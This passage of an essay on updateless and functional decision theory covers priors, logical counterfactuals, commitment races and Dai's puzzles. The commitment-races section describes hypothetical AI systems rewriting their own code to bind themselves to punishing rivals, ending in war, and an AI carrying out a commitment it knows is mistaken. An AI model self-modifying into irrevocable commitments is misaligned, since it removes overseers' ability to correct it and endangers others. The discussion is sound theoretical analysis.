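Suppose Ann and Ben are both updateless, want only money, and believe that the predictor is perfect. As before, she asks for $100 on heads, and on tails she pays $10,000 to anyone who would have paid on heads. Ann's prior gives heads a 50 per cent chance. Ben's prior gives a 99 per cent chance that the coin has two heads and a 1 per cent chance that it is fair, so he gives heads 99.5 per cent. They value a policy of paying as follows:

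- Ann: 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950
- Ben: 0.005 × $10,000 − 0.995 × $100 = −$49.50

The coin lands heads, and Ann and Ben can both see it. They follow the same theory, but Ann pays and Ben refuses. The answer switches between paying and refusing where the probability of heads is about 99 per cent.

Further evidence can sometimes lead Ann and Ben to act alike. Suppose that anyone who sees heads also sees a reliable report on the coin, and that the predictor takes this into account when she predicts what they will do. Ben can then adopt a policy of paying only if the report shows that the coin is fair, as Ann does when the coin is fair. He pays nothing if the coin has two heads, so the policy is worth 0.005 × $10,000 − 0.005 × $100 = $49.50. But the report would make no difference if Ben had initially been 99.5 per cent confident that this particular toss would land heads, whatever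 kind of coin it was.

In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Soto (2024) concludes from this kind of dependence that letting one's later acts depend on new information helps in some situations and invites exploitation in others, and that no rule for telling them apart works for every prior. Yudkowsky replied that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information, because it can learn anything and then respond as its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but pointed out that past selves with different priors would have wanted different responses. Two updateless agents may therefore fail to coordinate even if each does the best it can by its own prior.

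### The moment when updating stops

Another choice is when to fix the prior. An EDT agent that becomes updateless at noon will pay the $100 only if it had not learned by then that the coin landed heads.

This applies to reasoning as well as observation. Instead of tossing a coin, the predictor could use a remote digit of pi, asking for $100 if the digit is even and paying $10,000 if it is odd. An agent that has not calculated the digit can treat it like a coin toss and adopt a policy of paying. But if the agent calculates the digit before choosing a policy and finds that it is even, it knows that the digit could never have been odd. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory* predicts that several older theories fail in this case for that reason, including Justin Fisher's disposition-based theory and David Gauthier's theory, which Schwarz considers close relatives of FDT. So an updateless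 agent needs a starting point in its own reasoning as well as in time, and the trade-off between fixing a policy too soon and too late applies to both.

One of Soto's readers suggested a compromise in which an agent updates on the results of calculations but not on observations. Such an agent would never have reason to avoid thinking, and would still cooperate in the more ordinary Newcomb-like problems. It would refuse to pay in the case of pi, but the reader thought such cases were rare and accepted the loss. Soto objected that the line between calculation and observation may not be sharp, as the philosopher W. V. Quine argued. Soto added that even if every agent drew the line in the same place, some might still see an advantage in ignoring what they could calculate, and the others would then have to deal with them. The reader did not see why such agents were a problem. The compromise looks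 reasonable for an agent that rarely bargains with others of its own kind, but neither side offered evidence about how often the difficult cases would come up.

### Supposing something impossible

An FDT agent must also consider what would happen if its procedure returned a different answer. If the procedure is a fixed mathematical function, it can return only one answer for a given input, so any other answer is as impossible as 6288 + 1048 equaling something other than 7336.

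Yudkowsky and Soares wanted an operation that would take any statement, true or false, and revise the agent's probabilities as if the statement were true. They could not define one, so their formula has to be given a diagram of what depends on what. They also considered having the agent imagine that it used a different decision function. But the agent would then have to imagine that everyone who had predicted its real function had predicted the new function's answers instead, which raises the original problem.

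*Contaminated Worlds Theory* illustrates the many ways to read such a supposition. If 6288 + 1048 is not 7336 and the rest of arithmetic stays the same, subtracting 1048 from both sides shows that 6288 does not equal itself, and it soon follows that no number does. Alternatively, addition might work differently for only some numbers. The supposition alone doesn't determine which of these the agent should imagine.

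Schwarz raises a similar worry in *On Functional Decision Theory*. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a false statement. If FDT in fact recommends one box, then "if FDT recommended both boxes, the opaque box would be empty" is true, but so is "if FDT recommended both boxes, the opaque box would contain a million". He also asks whether supposing a different answer to one problem changes FDT's answers to others. If it may, the agent could choose an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem.

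Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the difficulty is technical, since mathematicians reason without trouble about what would follow if a conjecture were false. This is partly fair, but mathematicians usually do this before they know whether the conjecture is true. An FDT agent may have to keep imagining that it takes both boxes after working out that it will take one.

An agent can avoid impossible suppositions in at least two ways. Schwarz asks why it could not instead suppose that it is the kind of agent who takes both boxes, since such agents could exist. The agent could also treat the output of its own procedure as uncertain and ask what it would expect on learning that output. This second approach is close to Dai's original one, and Yudkowsky and Soares describe it as an evidential version of FDT. They did not adopt it because nobody had defined the probabilities it needs for logically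 false statements. The two approaches might give different answers about the seller who relies on a hidden trait, so two agents who call themselves followers of FDT could choose differently even if they share a prior and a starting point.

### Commitment races

Agents might not settle these matters by thinking more before they choose. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, explains why they may have an incentive to think less. He considers agents that look only at the expected consequences of their acts and ignore how their options came about. Such an agent makes threats when it expects the victim to give in, and gives in to threats it finds credible. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If two of these agents played it, each would want to throw away the steering wheel before the other did.

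An agent counts as committing first if it commits before learning what the others have committed to, even if they committed earlier. Becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, so an agent is under pressure to do it early, while it still knows little about other agents and bargaining.

In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each think for a while and then rewrite themselves to punish bullies severely. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution allows, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, they cannot avoid war.

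These standards can clash. Suppose the systems are dividing 100 units of energy, and the second cannot use more than 50. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two gains, which gives each system 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of its maximum possible gain, so the first gets about 67 and the second about 33. If the first insists on 67 and the second on 50, their demands add up to 117. Each regards the other as a bully and has committed itself to punishing bullies. Greater intelligence when they meet would not help if neither can withdraw its commitment.

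Kokotajlo argues that intelligent systems, even if they foresaw this, would commit sooner than was good for them collectively, because they would weigh the benefits of further thought against the advantage of committing first. He also doubts that the rarity of such disasters among people is reassuring, because an AI system could make a binding commitment just by changing its code. He was not certain that commitment races would be a serious problem in practice.

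Others have proposed ways to resist this pressure. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued that a superintelligent system could do so by not simulating its rivals until it had made its own commitment. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, and then claimed only that the proposal could stop a small overlap between demands from turning into a disaster. Another proposal would delay when any commitment becomes binding, so that agents can withdraw commitments that clash. This requires the agents to adopt the same procedure beforehand, and may set off new races over the delay.

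Soto doubts that superintelligence makes the problem easy. A system finds it easier to beat a human at Go as it improves, but not to beat a copy of itself, because the copy improves too. Better systems would find more reliable ways to cooperate, but also cleverer ways to get a little more than their share, and it is an open question which effect would be larger. Yudkowsky expects superintelligent systems to coordinate well, but Soto has found no convincing argument for this.

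### Whether these choices are goals, priors or errors

An updateless agent's prior is a set of probabilities, but it works much like a goal. An agent that updates will usually revise a poor prior as evidence comes in, whereas an updateless agent keeps multiplying each possible history's utility by its original weight, and only the product affects what it does. Ben gives heads 199 times the weight of tails. An agent with Ann's prior that cared 199 times as much about money in worlds where the coin landed heads would make the same choices as Ben in this problem. No amount of intelligence would make that agent agree with Ann, nor would it make Ben agree with her unless their disagreement concerns something his policy can take into account, such as the inspection report.

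Dai raises a similar point in his list of puzzles. Under UDT, different views about how to reason when one might be any of several copies become different preferences, and he asks whether that is right and where such preferences would come from. He also points out that UDT's utility function cannot represent indexical values, such as caring more about oneself than about an exact copy. Humans seem to have such values, but they are not stable. Someone about to be copied may care equally about both successors, while each successor will care mainly about itself. Some people therefore see the whole dispute between CDT and FDT as one about preferences, in which the CDT agent cares only about the copy it finds itself to be.

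If priors belong to the theory, there are at least as many updateless theories as there are priors that lead to different choices. Reflective stability does not reduce that number, because each agent approves of its own prior. If priors are instead beliefs that an agent brings to its theory, Ann and Ben share a theory, and the updateless family may have only a few members. The first way of counting is better for predicting behaviour, since we cannot predict whether Ben will pay just from knowing that he is updateless.

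Disagreements about logical counterfactuals are more likely to involve errors that further thought would correct. Whether a seller's prediction depends on the buyer's reasoning seems to have a definite answer, and a buyer who gets it wrong loses money, which is a failure by its own standards. But agents may not discover such mistakes. Two similar agents who wrongly believe that their choices are unconnected will both defect, and may never see what would have happened if they had cooperated. Some of the disagreement may also come from an unclear question, as with the sum that isn't 7336, in which case further thought could lead to several reasonable conventions.

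Another of Dai's puzzles shows that even a correct account of these links would leave some choices unsettled. Suppose 90 per cent of a large population follows UDT and 10 per cent follows CDT, nobody can tell who follows which, and random pairs play a single prisoner's dilemma. If both players cooperate, each gets 2. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets nothing.

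- UDT agents, who cooperate: 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8
- CDT agents, who defect: 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8

The UDT agents are right to cooperate by their own standard, because they would get only 1 each if they all defected. Yet the CDT agents get exactly 1 more than the UDT agents, whatever the proportions, as long as the UDT agents keep cooperating. Dai asks what this implies but does not answer. A UDT agent could not get the CDT agents' higher payoff just by defecting, because the other UDT agents would reason the same way and defect too.

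Premature commitments are errors because the agent might come to regret them by its own standards. When Kokotajlo first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and he was later glad that he had not been able to bind himself. An AI system that can edit its own code might be able to bind itself, and it could then fully understand its mistake and still carry out the commitment.
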